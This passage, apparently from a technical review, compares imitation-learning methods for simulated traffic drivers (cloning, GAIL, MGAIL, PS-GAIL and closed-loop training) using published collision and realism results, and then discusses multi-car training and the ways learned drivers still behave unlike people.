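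In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested such a reward on a simulated hopping robot. They fixed the discriminator at 0.5, so the policy received no information from the demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioral cloning. The same reward formula can do harm when a task should end quickly. On a robot-arm task demonstrated by people, the policy completely failed to imitate them, even with 600 demonstrations, because it could earn more reward by delaying. To remove this bias, Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also learn a reward for the end of a run, so that ending can be good or bad depending on what the demonstrators did.

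On a freeway, the bias toward surviving happens to favor the right behavior. Kuefler and colleagues did not train a driver with a fixed discriminator, so we don't know how much of their result this bias explains. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a reward for surviving gives the policy no reason to change lanes as often as people do.

Ho and Ermon first established GAIL's advantage over cloning in robot experiments, where they kept only one in every 20 steps of each demonstration to make the tasks harder. Kostrikov and colleagues also note that cloning is competitive with GAIL on these tasks when trained on complete demonstrations.

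### A second comparison at Waymo

Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Symphony*, using MGAIL, the version that passes gradients through the simulator. Their data came from Waymo's cars, in a private dataset and a public one, selected for interactions such as merges and turns at intersections. In each ten-second scene, the model drove Waymo's car and another car likely to interact with it, and the simulator replayed the others. Their collision rate is the share of scenes in which at least one of the two cars driven by the model hits something.

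| | Collision rate, private data | Collision rate, public data | Time off road, private data | Time off road, public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 16.65% | 24.65% | 2.16% | 2.75% |
| MGAIL | 5.34% | 9.48% | 0.83% | 1.62% |
| Pure replay | 0.99% | 3.04% | 0.40% | 0.96% |

The row for pure replay gives the rates when every car follows its recorded path. They are above zero because of measurement errors, such as misjudging a distant car's position. Both learned drivers did much worse, and cloning did worst by a wide margin.

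Some of the gap could come from how the two policies controlled their cars rather than how they were trained. The cloned policy chose from 147 combinations of acceleration and steering angle, while the MGAIL policy moved its car directly by any distance in any direction.

The MGAIL cars crashed less often but followed the recorded drivers less closely. On the private data, they were on average 7.32 m from their recorded positions, compared with 5.80 m for the cloned cars. To measure variety, Igl and colleagues ran every scene 16 times and kept only the run closest to the recording, since a model that produces many plausible outcomes should come close at least once. The average distance in these runs was 3.95 m for MGAIL and 2.16 m for cloning, so MGAIL covered the range of human choices less well.

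When the researchers doubled the length of the runs to 20 seconds, the collision rates on the private data rose to 25.56% for cloning and 14.15% for MGAIL. Cloning's rate went from about three times MGAIL's to less than twice. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that GAIL's safety advantage widens on longer drives. The theoretical results allow cloning's error to grow faster with the length of the drive, but they concern only the worst case. The collision rate also counts a scene only once however many crashes it contains, which holds down cloning's higher figure.

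The lowest collision rate on the private data came from using the discriminator to filter a cloned driver's behavior instead of as a reward. Igl and colleagues ran 16 copies of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds, they discarded the half that the discriminator scored as least human and duplicated the rest. During training they did the same with four copies and added the surviving runs to the cloned policy's training data. With this search, the cloned policy's collision rate fell from 16.65% to 1.84%, compared with 5.34% for MGAIL.

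### The Bosch comparison

A comparison of training methods has to use the same network for each, because a better network can greatly change how a cloned driver performs. In *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), the off-road rate of cloned drivers fell from 32.1% with a simple network to 0.7% with a transformer that received a more structured description of the scene. The collision rate fell much less, from 45.8% to 31.1%.

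In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2025) trained one network architecture in several ways on exiD, a set of drone recordings of German highway entries and exits. The network represents the cars in a scene as points in a graph and passes information between neighboring points. Only its last layers change, depending on whether a method needs a single action or a probability distribution. The researchers split the recordings into 5,750 ten-second scenes, using 4,461 for training, 737 for tuning and 552 for the final test. In the test, each car followed its recording for the first three steps after it appeared, and then the model took over. The model drove every car in the scene this way, about 26 on average, and chose actions twice per second. The researchers trained each method five times from different random starting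 points to see how much the results varied.

Besides cloning and MGAIL, they tested deterministic closed-loop training. This method also lets the policy practice in a simulator, but it has no discriminator. The policy outputs one action for each situation, drives through the whole scene, and receives the loss

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} d(s_t,\tilde s_t),$$

where *s*ₜ is the recorded situation at step *t*, *s̃*ₜ is the simulated one, and *d* is the squared distance between each car's two positions, averaged over the cars. The distance counts sideways and forward errors with different weights, because cars on a highway move much less sideways. As in MGAIL, the gradients pass through the simulator.

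When a car points half a degree away from its lane, the cloning loss includes only that half degree, while the closed-loop loss includes the roughly 2 m that the car drifts in ten seconds. This pushes the policy to correct the drift early. The closed-loop loss also doesn't require a recorded action for a car near the edge of the road, because the recorded position is enough to show which way the car should move.

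The table gives the main results. The collision rate is the share of cars that hit another car during a scene, and the off-road rate is the share of time steps that cars spend outside the highway lanes. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five training runs.

| Driver | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, random actions (Gaussian) | 2.67% ± 0.11 | 6.42% ± 0.42 |
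| Cloning, single action | 3.10% ± 0.65 | 4.36% ± 0.73 |
| MGAIL with cloning | 1.70% ± 0.58 | 2.95% ± 1.20 |
| Deterministic closed-loop training | 0.51% ± 0.11 | 0.68% ± 0.31 |
| MGAIL with deterministic closed-loop training | 0.39% ± 0.06 | 0.59% ± 0.35 |
| IDM with MOBIL | 0.80% | 0.00% |

MGAIL with cloning crashed and left the road less often than ordinary behavioral cloning, which confirms the earlier studies' finding in traffic where every car reacts. It still crashed twice as often as IDM with MOBIL, the hand-written driver. Only the drivers trained in closed loop to stay close to the recorded path crashed less often than IDM with MOBIL, but they all sometimes left the road, which IDM with MOBIL never did.

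Even the best model in the table is far less safe than a human driver. Its collision rate of 0.39% amounts to about one crash every 43 minutes of driving, assuming every car drove for the full ten seconds. On the same assumption, Gaussian cloning would crash about once every six minutes.

Bitzer and colleagues also measured how realistic the driving was by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the simulated and recorded distributions of speeds, accelerations and numbers of lane changes. Position error here is the average distance from the recorded path over five seconds.

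| Driver | Position error | Speed divergence (× 100) | Acceleration divergence (× 100) | Lane-change divergence (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, random actions (Gaussian) | 2.22 m | 0.63 | 8.02 | 2.28 |
| Cloning, single action | 4.15 m | 3.51 | 12.54 | 1.50 |
| MGAIL with cloning | 1.95 m | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| Deterministic closed-loop training | 1.25 m | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| MGAIL with deterministic closed-loop training | 0.93 m | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
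| IDM with MOBIL | 5.31 m | 4.00 | 17.64 | 0.23 |

IDM with MOBIL was fairly safe but accelerated and braked very differently from people. It had the largest position error of the six models but the most realistic number of lane changes.

### How much the discriminator adds

The fairest baseline for measuring the effect of closed-loop training is the cloned driver that outputs a single action, because Bitzer and colleagues started deterministic closed-loop training from its weights. This training cut the collision rate from 3.10% to 0.51% and the off-road rate from 4.36% to 0.68%, a fall of about 84% each. Adding the adversarial loss lowered the rates further, to 0.39% and 0.59%. The adversarial loss therefore accounts for 0.12 of the total 2.71-percentage-point fall in the collision rate, or about 4%. It accounts for about 2% of the fall in the off-road rate, and that difference of 0.09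 points is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

This calculation somewhat understates the discriminator's effect, because the discriminator was added last, when there was little left to improve. It removed about a quarter of the remaining collisions. One could instead start from Gaussian cloning and add MGAIL, which reduced collisions by 36% and off-road driving by 54%. But that change also introduced practice, because the discriminator scores situations that the policy has driven into and can't be tested without letting the policy drive. The comparison between the last two learned drivers is also imperfect, because the combined version samples its actions from a Gaussian and started from a different cloned network.

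The survival reward in the 2017 experiments should not affect the Bosch study's results, because every scene ran for its full length and the policy couldn't lose reward by ending one early.

The discriminator improved realism more. Adding it to deterministic closed-loop training reduced the position error from 1.25 m to 0.93 m and cut the speed divergence by more than half. The distributions of accelerations and lane changes also moved closer to those of human drivers, although the lane-change scores varied a lot between runs.

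Recent work on trajectory prediction, in which a network forecasts several seconds of a car's path at once, supports the importance of closed-loop training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports simulated tests at a crowded intersection in Frankfurt. When the car followed a single six-second forecast, the collision rate was 1.31% with closed-loop training and 1.43% without it. When the car made a new forecast every half second, so that each forecast started from a situation the previous ones had created, the rate rose to 5.81% with closed-loop training and 14.04% without it.

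*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) extends the comparison to three benchmarks, one of which uses an existing prediction network unchanged. When the car replanned most often, closed-loop training reduced collisions by 17% to 35% and off-road driving by 10% to 67%. These gains are smaller than Bosch's, but as in Frankfurt, the two kinds of training gave similar results when the car followed a single forecast.

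A designer can also keep a car in its lane without a discriminator or any practice, by building the lane into the loss. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, recorded a person driving a Toyota Prius and trained a network to plan similar paths. An ordinary cloned version drifted out of its lane within a few seconds. The other version output a few control points that define a smooth curve, and its loss heavily penalized any point outside the lane. Such a curve never leaves the area enclosed by its control points, so keeping the points in the lane also keeps the path there. This version stayed in its lane in the same test, but in some artificial scenes it still came within one second of hitting the car ahead.

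### Tuning and the choice of road

Bitzer and colleagues warn against concluding that deterministic training is better than adversarial training in general, because their result may depend on how well they tuned MGAIL, which is harder to train. They searched for good settings for every method, but MGAIL remained sensitive to its design. When they replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several, MGAIL with cloning had a collision rate of 2.87% ± 2.42, barely below the corresponding cloned driver's 3.10%. The standard deviation is almost as large as the average because some training runs went much worse than others. Adding the deterministic closed-loop loss lowered the rate to 0.35% ± 0.19, and they think this loss steadied the adversarial training.

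Deterministic training also needed tuning. When it gave sideways and forward errors equal weight, its collision rate was 1.10%, and its off-road rate, 3.05%, was no better than MGAIL's. Much of the method's success therefore came from a weighting the researchers chose by hand, whereas a discriminator learns from the data which differences matter.

Bitzer and colleagues also warn that highway traffic may offer drivers so few alternatives at any moment that a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same situation in the same way, does well. Suppose half the drivers in a lane take the left branch of a fork and half take the right, and nothing in the scene indicates which they will choose. The single path with the smallest average squared error runs between the branches, towards the barrier. A policy that draws its actions at random can learn to take either branch, although the Waymo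 results show that adversarial training may still miss some of the choices people make. Bitzer and colleagues did not test their simulated drivers at city intersections, where such choices are common and deterministic training would be at its greatest disadvantage.

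## What changes when one policy drives every car?

To simulate a whole road, a learned driver has to control dozens of cars that respond to each other. The 2017 highway driver was trained to control one car at a time, while the cars around it mostly replayed the movements of real drivers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that when a policy trained this way drives many cars at once, its performance deteriorates rapidly. Their 2018 remedy, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), trains the policy among copies of itself.

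### Why copies of one driver disturb each other

Practice in a simulator protects a policy against covariate shift only if the simulator behaves the same way in training and in use. On a road with *M* cars, the next state depends on what every car does:

$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\,a^1_t,\,a^2_t,\dots,a^M_t),$$

where *aⁱ* is the action of car *i*. In single-car training the policy chooses only *a*¹, and the recording supplies the rest. The policy learns to match the human occupancy measure in that kind of traffic. If copies of the policy then choose *a*² to *aᴹ* as well, the same action by the first car can lead to a different next state. The policy meets situations it has not practiced, and covariate shift returns.

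Replacing the neighbors with copies matters mainly because the copies pass the policy's errors on to each other. Suppose the policy brakes 20% harder than the car in front. In single-car training, a human ahead brakes at 2 m/s², the policy brakes at 2.4 m/s², and the replayed car behind carries on as recorded, so the error doesn't spread. In a line of copies, the second copy brakes at 2.9 m/s², the third at 3.5, which already counts as a hard brake, and the fifth at 5.0. A car that drifts over a lane marking can also disturb cars in the next lane. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe small errors by one vehicle destabilizing its neighbors until many cars in the scene fail.

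### Traffic as a game

They model the road as a Markov game, the standard mathematical description of several decision-makers acting in one environment. A Markov game has a set of states, and each player has a set of actions and a reward function. A rule like the one above determines how everyone's actions produce the next state. Each driver sees only an observation *o*, the part of the state that the car's simulated sensors pick up. As in single-car training, the critic's score replaces the drivers' unknown rewards.

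In the general version of the game, every car could have its own policy and its own reward. Bhattacharyya and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions, and they acknowledge that real traffic violates all of them:

- All cars receive the same kinds of observation and choose from the same actions. A loaded truck violates this assumption because it can't accelerate like a small car.
- A car's reward depends on the state and its own action, and not on what the others do at that moment: *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*¹, …, *aᴹ*) = *Rᵢ*(*s*, *aⁱ*). A driver who wants to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so violates it.
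- Every car has the same reward function. Real drivers differ, since some care more about a smooth ride and others about keeping their distance.

The first two assumptions are probably tolerable on a freeway. For the first, the group trained only on recordings of cars, leaving out trucks, buses and motorcycles, according to its 2020 overview, and the policy also receives each vehicle's length and width. Under the second, a simulated driver can't take account of a neighbor's lane change at the moment it begins, but it can react a tenth of a second later, when the neighbor's movement appears in the state. The third assumption does more harm. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) that a single policy trained on many kinds of driver tends to learn their average.

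### One network for every driver

The assumptions let every car use the same neural network. This idea comes from *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017), which compared three ways to train cooperating agents.

A central controller could receive every agent's observations and choose every agent's actions, but the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, eight pursuers on a grid each had five possible moves, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 joint moves. Choosing each pursuer's move separately takes only 40 outputs, but the controller still has to process all the observations together, and their possible combinations also grow exponentially in number.

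Alternatively, each agent could learn its own policy. On a road with 100 cars this would mean training 100 networks, none of which would benefit from the others' experience. Gupta and colleagues found that sharing one network scaled best. With shared parameters θ, the probability of everybody's actions is a simple product:

$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^M\mid o^1,\dots,o^M)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a^i\mid o^i).$$

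Cars that share a network can still act differently because each one feeds the network its own observation. A car closing on a slow vehicle brakes, while another with an empty lane ahead speeds up. The network also keeps a separate memory of each car's recent observations, and each action is a separate random draw. However, nothing in the network identifies the individual driver. Gupta and colleagues gave every agent an index number as an extra input, but the highway policy has no such input. Two cars with the same history of observations therefore have the same probability of every action, whereas a timid person and an aggressive one would have different probabilities.

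### The training loop

PS-GAIL extends the loop that trains a single driver. Each round has six steps:

1. The training schedule sets *m*, the number of cars that the policy will drive.
2. The simulator loads a moment from the freeway recordings and picks *m* cars at random. The current policy drives them for up to 20 seconds, at ten steps per second, while the other cars replay their recorded movements.
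3. The critic scores every observation-action pair from every controlled car. The score, after rescaling, is the reward for that car at that step.
4. The program pools the pairs from all *m* cars into one batch, as though they came from a single driver.
5. TRPO uses the batch to update the shared policy.
6. The critic trains on a mixture of human and simulated pairs, so that it gives higher scores to the human ones.

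In the fifth step, TRPO looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}\,A(o,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\Delta .$$

The fraction compares how likely the new and old policies are to take an action, and *A* is again the advantage. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set Δ, which limits the size of each update, to 0.1. Because all the cars share θ, an update based on one car's merge changes how every car merges in the next round.

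Pooling also produces training data quickly. If 100 cars all drive for the full 20 seconds, one run yields 20,000 pairs, so two runs fill the batch of 40,000 used late in training. A single car would need 200 runs. The pooled data are less varied than data from 200 separate runs would be, though, because cars in the same traffic jam face similar situations.

The policy network is a recurrent layer of 64 gated units that receives the observation directly. The researchers kept the 20 simulated sensor beams and the flags for crashing and reversing, and replaced the off-road flag with one for leaving the lane. They added the time gap, the time to collision, and the distance, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead. These additions should help the policy detect a car that slips between two beams, at least if it is directly in front. The new inputs also include the car's own acceleration and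 turn rate, which are close to the previous action that Kuefler and colleagues had withheld. The 2018 experiments do not show whether the policy relied too heavily on these two inputs.

### Adding cars gradually

When a policy trains among copies of itself, each change to the policy also changes the surrounding traffic, so a reaction that worked in one round may not work in the next. This problem would be worst at the start, when 100 untrained drivers would behave erratically around each other. The policy would then spend much of its time in pileups, where it would learn little about ordinary driving.

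Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a schedule of increasingly difficult tasks. Gupta and colleagues had used a probability distribution over the number of agents, shifting it toward larger groups as training went on. The highway version simply adds cars in fixed steps:

| | First phase | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training rounds | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cars driven by the policy | 10 more every 200 rounds | 100 |
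| Observation-action pairs per batch | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If the policy drives ten cars at the start of the first phase, it drives 50 by the end, and the number then doubles to 100. Early in training, most of the surrounding cars still follow human recordings, so the policy learns in fairly normal traffic.

Raising the discount factor also makes the task harder. At 0.95, a reward 1.4 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, so the policy learns mainly from near-term rewards. At 0.99, the weight takes seven seconds to halve, so training also has to account for consequences that pass through several other cars. The larger batches help because these longer-term rewards are noisier.

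In the 2018 experiments, this curriculum increased only the number of cars. The limit on simulated drives stayed at 20 seconds, though Rahmani and colleagues describe the curriculum as lengthening the drives. Guo and colleagues report that other researchers have lengthened the drives instead.

### Why the critic has no memory

The Wasserstein critic is an ordinary network with layers of 128, 128 and 64 units. It trains on batches of 2,000 pairs, half from the NGSIM recordings and half from the simulated cars, with a learning rate of 0.0004 and a gradient penalty weight of 2. Each training step randomly switches off 20% of its units, a standard precaution against memorizing the data.

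Unlike the policy, the critic has no memory and scores each tenth of a second separately. A critic with memory could use a car's recent history, which would help when another vehicle is temporarily hidden. But its designers would have to decide when it should give a score, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues saw problems with both options they considered.

A critic with memory overfits if it scores every step. It assigns large negative scores from the start of a drive, even to a car that closely resembles a real one, and the policy can't learn much from them. If it scores only at the end, the policy receives a single score for 200 steps of driving, and training has to determine which actions were responsible for it. A known method for estimating step-by-step scores would have required much more simulation. The simpler critic, without memory, produced good policies, so the researchers left memory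 for later work.

The drawback is that some unnatural behavior is hard to detect. If a car changes lanes and immediately changes back, each moment can look like part of an ordinary lane change. The critic can penalize the policy for changing lanes too often overall, but it cannot directly detect that the two maneuvers together were pointless.

### The 100-car test

The researchers trained three policies with single-car GAIL and three with PS-GAIL. They averaged the results over 10,000 runs of up to 20 seconds each, with one policy driving 100 cars in each run. Every policy therefore drove among copies of itself, but only the PS-GAIL policies had trained that way.

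The PS-GAIL cars stayed closer to the recorded drivers in position, speed and place within the lane than cars driven by the single-car policies. The gap grew with time as the single-car policies' errors accumulated. The PS-GAIL cars were also less likely to crash, brake hard or leave the road. As with the 2017 results, the researchers published charts without exact values.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many of the recorded cars they replaced with controlled ones, left the others on their recorded paths, and calculated the average position error over the whole run. As the number of controlled cars increased, the single-car policy's error rose steeply, while PS-GAIL's rose much more slowly. This is good evidence for the covariate-shift explanation. If the single-car policy were just a worse driver, its error would be larger at every number of cars, but we would have no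 particular reason to expect it to rise so steeply as more cars were replaced.

Some increase in position error is unavoidable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2019) note that two nearly identical traffic scenes can look very different after a few seconds, because each small change affects other drivers. Even 100 real people starting from the same positions would not reproduce the recording. The lower rates of crashing and leaving the road are therefore more convincing evidence that PS-GAIL drives better.

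The researchers did not report a version without the gradual curriculum, so the experiment does not separate the curriculum's effect from that of practicing among copies. The test also used 100 cars, the number on which PS-GAIL had been fine-tuned. That is a reasonable choice for a traffic simulator, where the policy has to drive many cars, but it favored PS-GAIL. A year later, the same group wrote that PS-GAIL still left considerable room for improvement in crashes, off-road driving and hard braking.

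### A second test on German highways

In the Bosch study, Bitzer and colleagues checked the same idea with newer methods and published exact figures. They trained each closed-loop method in two ways, either with the model driving every car in the scene or with it driving one randomly chosen car among replayed ones. They then tested every policy by having it drive all the cars.

The table compares the two kinds of training. "Gaussian" policies draw their actions from a single bell curve, and "mixture" policies draw theirs from a sum of several. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

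| Driver | Collisions, trained driving all cars | Collisions, trained driving one car | Off-road, trained driving all cars | Off-road, trained driving one car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic closed-loop training | 0.51% ± 0.11 | 0.63% ± 0.16 | 0.68% ± 0.31 | 1.46% ± 0.38 |
| MGAIL with cloning (Gaussian) | 1.70% ± 0.58 | 2.65% ± 0.27 | 2.95% ± 1.20 | 4.57% ± 0.67 |
| MGAIL with cloning (mixture) | 2.87% ± 2.42 | 1.88% ± 0.25 | 2.77% ± 0.52 | 3.74% ± 0.16 |
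| MGAIL with deterministic training (Gaussian) | 0.39% ± 0.06 | 0.65% ± 0.21 | 0.59% ± 0.35 | 1.59% ± 0.50 |
| MGAIL with deterministic training (mixture) | 0.35% ± 0.19 | 0.44% ± 0.31 | 0.36% ± 0.32 | 1.12% ± 0.59 |

Training with the policy controlling every car usually produced a better driver than training it among replayed cars. For MGAIL with deterministic training and a single bell curve, it cut the collision rate from 0.65% to 0.39%, the off-road rate by more than half, and the average distance from the recorded path from 1.16 m to 0.93 m. But the policy trained among replayed cars matched the human number of lane changes more closely.

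The collision rates reverse order for MGAIL with cloning and a mixture of bell curves, at 2.87% after training with all cars and 1.88% after training with one. The all-car runs varied too much to establish that single-car training is safer for this method, but they suggest that all-car training can fail badly. Their policies averaged 7.80 m from the recorded path, compared with 2.16 m after single-car training. When the steadying deterministic loss replaced the cloning loss, the all-car version again had the lower collision rate.

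Adding a penalty for collisions had mixed results. For MGAIL with deterministic training and a single bell curve, the collision rate was 0.17% with all-car training and 1.28% with single-car training. With the penalty added to deterministic training alone, both rates were 0.39%, and the policy trained with one car left the road less often.

The differences in the table are mostly modest, whereas in the 2018 curves the single-car policy got worse quickly. The Bosch test was easier, with about 26 cars per scene instead of 100 and drives half as long. The deterministic loss probably helps too. If a policy stays close to the recorded paths, its copies behave much like the replayed cars it trained with, so the traffic changes less when they replace those cars.

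Part of the benefit in the Bosch study may come from extra practice. Each training method went through the same scenes 100 times, but when the policy controlled every car, each pass gave it many times more simulated driving to learn from. The 2018 comparison controls for this better, because both kinds of policy trained for the same number of rounds with the same batch sizes. PS-GAIL still performed better, so extra practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

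### City streets

*Learning to Simulate Vehicle Trajectories from Demonstrations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extended the shared-policy approach from freeways to streets with traffic lights. The policy receives the car's speed and position, the gap to the car ahead, the speed limit, and the phase of the next light and the distance to it. It outputs only the car's next speed, so it doesn't steer.

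The shared policy was tested on recordings of a stretch of Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles with four intersections, and compared with cloning and a hand-written car-following rule with parameters fitted to the data. The shared policy had the smallest errors, 749 m in position and 5.7 m/s in speed, compared with 1,003 m and 7.6 m/s for cloning and 1,281 m and 10.3 m/s for the better version of the hand-written rule. A position error of 749 m is still very large for a street with four intersections, so the result supports the ranking of the methods more than the realism of the traffic.

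The shared policy also did best on four datasets from Hangzhou, China. On a network of 16 intersections, its position error was 158 m, compared with 286 m for the hand-written rule and 485 m for cloning. But the cameras there had recorded only where and when each car arrived. Zheng and colleagues generated the rest of each drive in a simulator with a preset driving policy, so these tests measure how well a model can learn to copy that policy rather than human drivers.

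Many cities have cameras at some intersections and nothing in between. *Learning to Simulate on Sparse Trajectory Data* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a discriminator trained to fill these gaps as well as to distinguish simulated driving from human driving. The simulator produces complete drives, and the program deletes most of their points to imitate the cameras' limited view. The discriminator learns to restore the deleted points, then fills the gaps in the human recordings. On the Los Angeles street, the researchers kept only 1,014 of 23,009 recorded points. Filling the gaps reduced the travel-time error from 30.5 seconds with ordinary GAIL to 19.7 seconds, and the position error from 445 m to 405 m.

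Parameter sharing is still common, although Guo and colleagues report that PS-GAIL is often unstable when many cars interact. Konstantinidis and colleagues train one policy for both vehicles and pedestrians. Its inputs include each road user's size and a flag for vulnerable road users, so the network can learn different behavior for a pedestrian and a truck in the same place.

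## In what ways do the learned drivers still behave unlike people?

A driver model can avoid most crashes and still drive unlike a person. The 2017 GAIL policy quickly alternated between steering slightly left and slightly right on straight roads, and it braked hard less often than people do. Policies that drive a hundred cars at once brake hard too often, and their cars also crash and leave the road. On long drives, the differences between cautious and aggressive drivers fade.

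Researchers found these faults by comparing the learned drivers with recordings of people. The recordings contain errors, so a driver that imitated them faithfully could still drive unlike a real person, but those errors don't easily explain why the learned drivers differ from the recordings themselves.

### Steering that alternates between left and right

Kuefler and colleagues found that their GAIL policy with memory matched the human distributions of speed, acceleration and time to collision well, but matched those of turn rate and jerk poorly. They think its actions resemble a person's on average but switch back and forth more. On a straight stretch, where a person would hold the wheel still, the policy alternated between small left and right turn rates.

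One possible explanation is that the discriminator scores each moment separately, so the order of the actions doesn't affect the score. Consider two cars traveling at 25 m/s that each take ten steering actions in one second. Every action is a turn rate of 0.01 radians per second, either to the left (L) or to the right (R):

| | Actions, one every tenth of a second | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth correction | L L L L L R R R R R | 1 |
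| Oscillation | L R L R L R L R L R | 9 |

The smooth correction moves the car about 6 cm to the left, and the oscillation moves it about 1 cm. Both turn-rate histograms contain five lefts and five rights. The discriminator also receives the car's heading and lane position, but the two cars' headings never differ by more than a quarter of a degree. If differences this small don't change the discriminator's output, both cars collect the same total reward.

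This explanation is untested, and it can't be complete. The two histograms in the example are identical, but the real policy's turn-rate histogram matched the human one poorly, and a discriminator could have detected that mismatch from single moments. Random draws probably contribute too, because the policy draws a new action from its bell curve every tenth of a second. If successive accelerations scatter independently by 0.2 m/s² around their mean, the jerk scatters by about 2.8 m/s³. The baseline that drew all its actions from one fixed bell curve had the same weakness on jerk.

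Two experiments could separate these causes. One would replace the random draws with the center of the bell curve and check whether the wobble disappears. The other would retrain the policy with a discriminator that also receives the previous action. PS-GAIL already comes close to the second setup, because its discriminator receives the car's current turn rate and acceleration and can compare each new action with the one before. But the measures its designers reported in 2019 do not include turn rate or jerk, so they do not show whether the wobble went away.

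A discriminator that received two successive actions could easily tell the sequences in the table apart, but adding memory can cause problems. PS-GAIL's designers found that a critic with a full memory overfitted the data. Even a discriminator with one step of memory would penalize the 2017 policy for reversing its previous action, which the researchers had left out of the policy's inputs. They had also smoothed the recordings, so the discriminator might learn to identify human driving by the filter's smoothness. It could then become too accurate to give the policy useful rewards.

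### Hard brakes and lane position

The 2017 GAIL policy rarely takes extreme actions, as Kuefler and colleagues note, which fits its shortage of hard brakes. Rare actions are hard for GAIL to learn because they barely affect its objective. If people brake hard in one step out of 1,000, and a policy never does but otherwise matches them, even the best possible discriminator raises the objective only from −1.3863 to −1.3856. The policy also has to try a hard brake before it can receive a reward for one. If it draws accelerations from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a value below −3 m/s² would come up about once in a billion draws. Training would have to shift the whole curve toward braking in the right situations, in small updates.

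The evidence on lane position is weaker. Kuefler and colleagues report that a controller that kept to the lane center had a nearly constant offset error of about 0.5 m, and they conclude that people do not always follow the center closely. Their description best fits the hand-written driver, which is designed to steer along the center line. The result therefore shows how people differ from a perfectly centered car, but provides little evidence of how GAIL differs from people.

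This error measure is also a poor test of whether a model reproduces the variety in human driving. If people's positions scatter by 0.5 m around the center, a car that always stays in the center has an error of 0.5 m. A model that draws its position at random from the correct human distribution does worse, at about 0.7 m, because its own scatter adds to theirs. Comparing the two distributions of lane positions would be fairer, but the 2017 study compared distributions only for speed, acceleration, turn rate, jerk and time to collision.

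### Faults in traffic with many learned drivers

The faults become more dangerous when a policy drives among copies of itself. PS-GAIL's drivers still collide, leave the road and brake hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found in 2019 that their lane changes and time gaps also matched the recordings less well than those of a version with hand-written penalties for these three faults.

A learned driver can brake hard too rarely when it is the only one in traffic and too often when it drives among copies of itself. On its own, it mostly follows people, who seldom force it to brake hard. In a line of copies, each car can exaggerate the braking of the one ahead until some have to brake hard. The discriminator may also give a well-driven car a low score because its neighbors are behaving oddly. Newer methods address this by splitting the discriminator into parts.

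PS-GAIL may also have lost an incentive to avoid crashes. The 2017 policy earned a positive reward at every step, so it lost future reward by crashing. PS-GAIL's rescaled rewards average zero, so many are negative. If a crash ends the run, a car collecting negative rewards no longer loses anything by crashing. The researchers did not test whether this matters in practice.

Learned drivers are more likely to crash on crowded roads. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) compared a GAIL policy with several versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) over five seconds of congested NGSIM traffic. The IDM drivers never collided, left the road or braked hard, but the GAIL policy did collide. It collided less often on the German highD recordings, which the paper attributes to the larger distances between cars. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach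 to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) trace such crashes to situations that are rare in the training data. The IDM's rule for keeping a distance still applies in those situations, whereas a neural network has to learn to avoid collisions from examples.

### How a shared policy averages its drivers

Bhattacharyya and colleagues derived in 2019 why a shared policy tends toward the average of its drivers. With an ideal critic and a network of unlimited capacity, training brings the policy's occupancy measure as close as possible, in squared distance, to those of all *n* recorded drivers. The closest match is their average:

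$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i(s,a).$$

Dividing by how often the policy visits each state gives the policy itself:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i \rho_i(s)}.$$

In each state, the policy copies each driver in proportion to how often that driver is in that state. Suppose half the drivers on a road follow one second behind the car ahead and the other half follow two seconds behind, which at 25 m/s means gaps of 25 m and 50 m. Mostly aggressive drivers have a 25 m gap, so when a simulated car has that gap, the policy acts like them and keeps it short. At 50 m, it acts like the cautious drivers.

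At 37.5 m, the aggressive drivers would move closer and the cautious ones would drop back, so the policy does each about half the time. Since it draws a new action ten times a second, these choices largely cancel out, and the car tends to stay at a distance that neither group prefers. A policy limited to a single bell curve would have the same problem, because the center of the curve would lie between the two reactions. A simulated driver can keep its initial style for a while, but random deviations may eventually carry it to this middle distance.

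An experiment that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe in their 2020 overview shows a similar loss of style. The demonstrations came from IDM and MOBIL programs on a simulated oval track, with four settings:

- Aggressive drivers went fast and followed closely.
- Passive drivers went slowly and kept long gaps.
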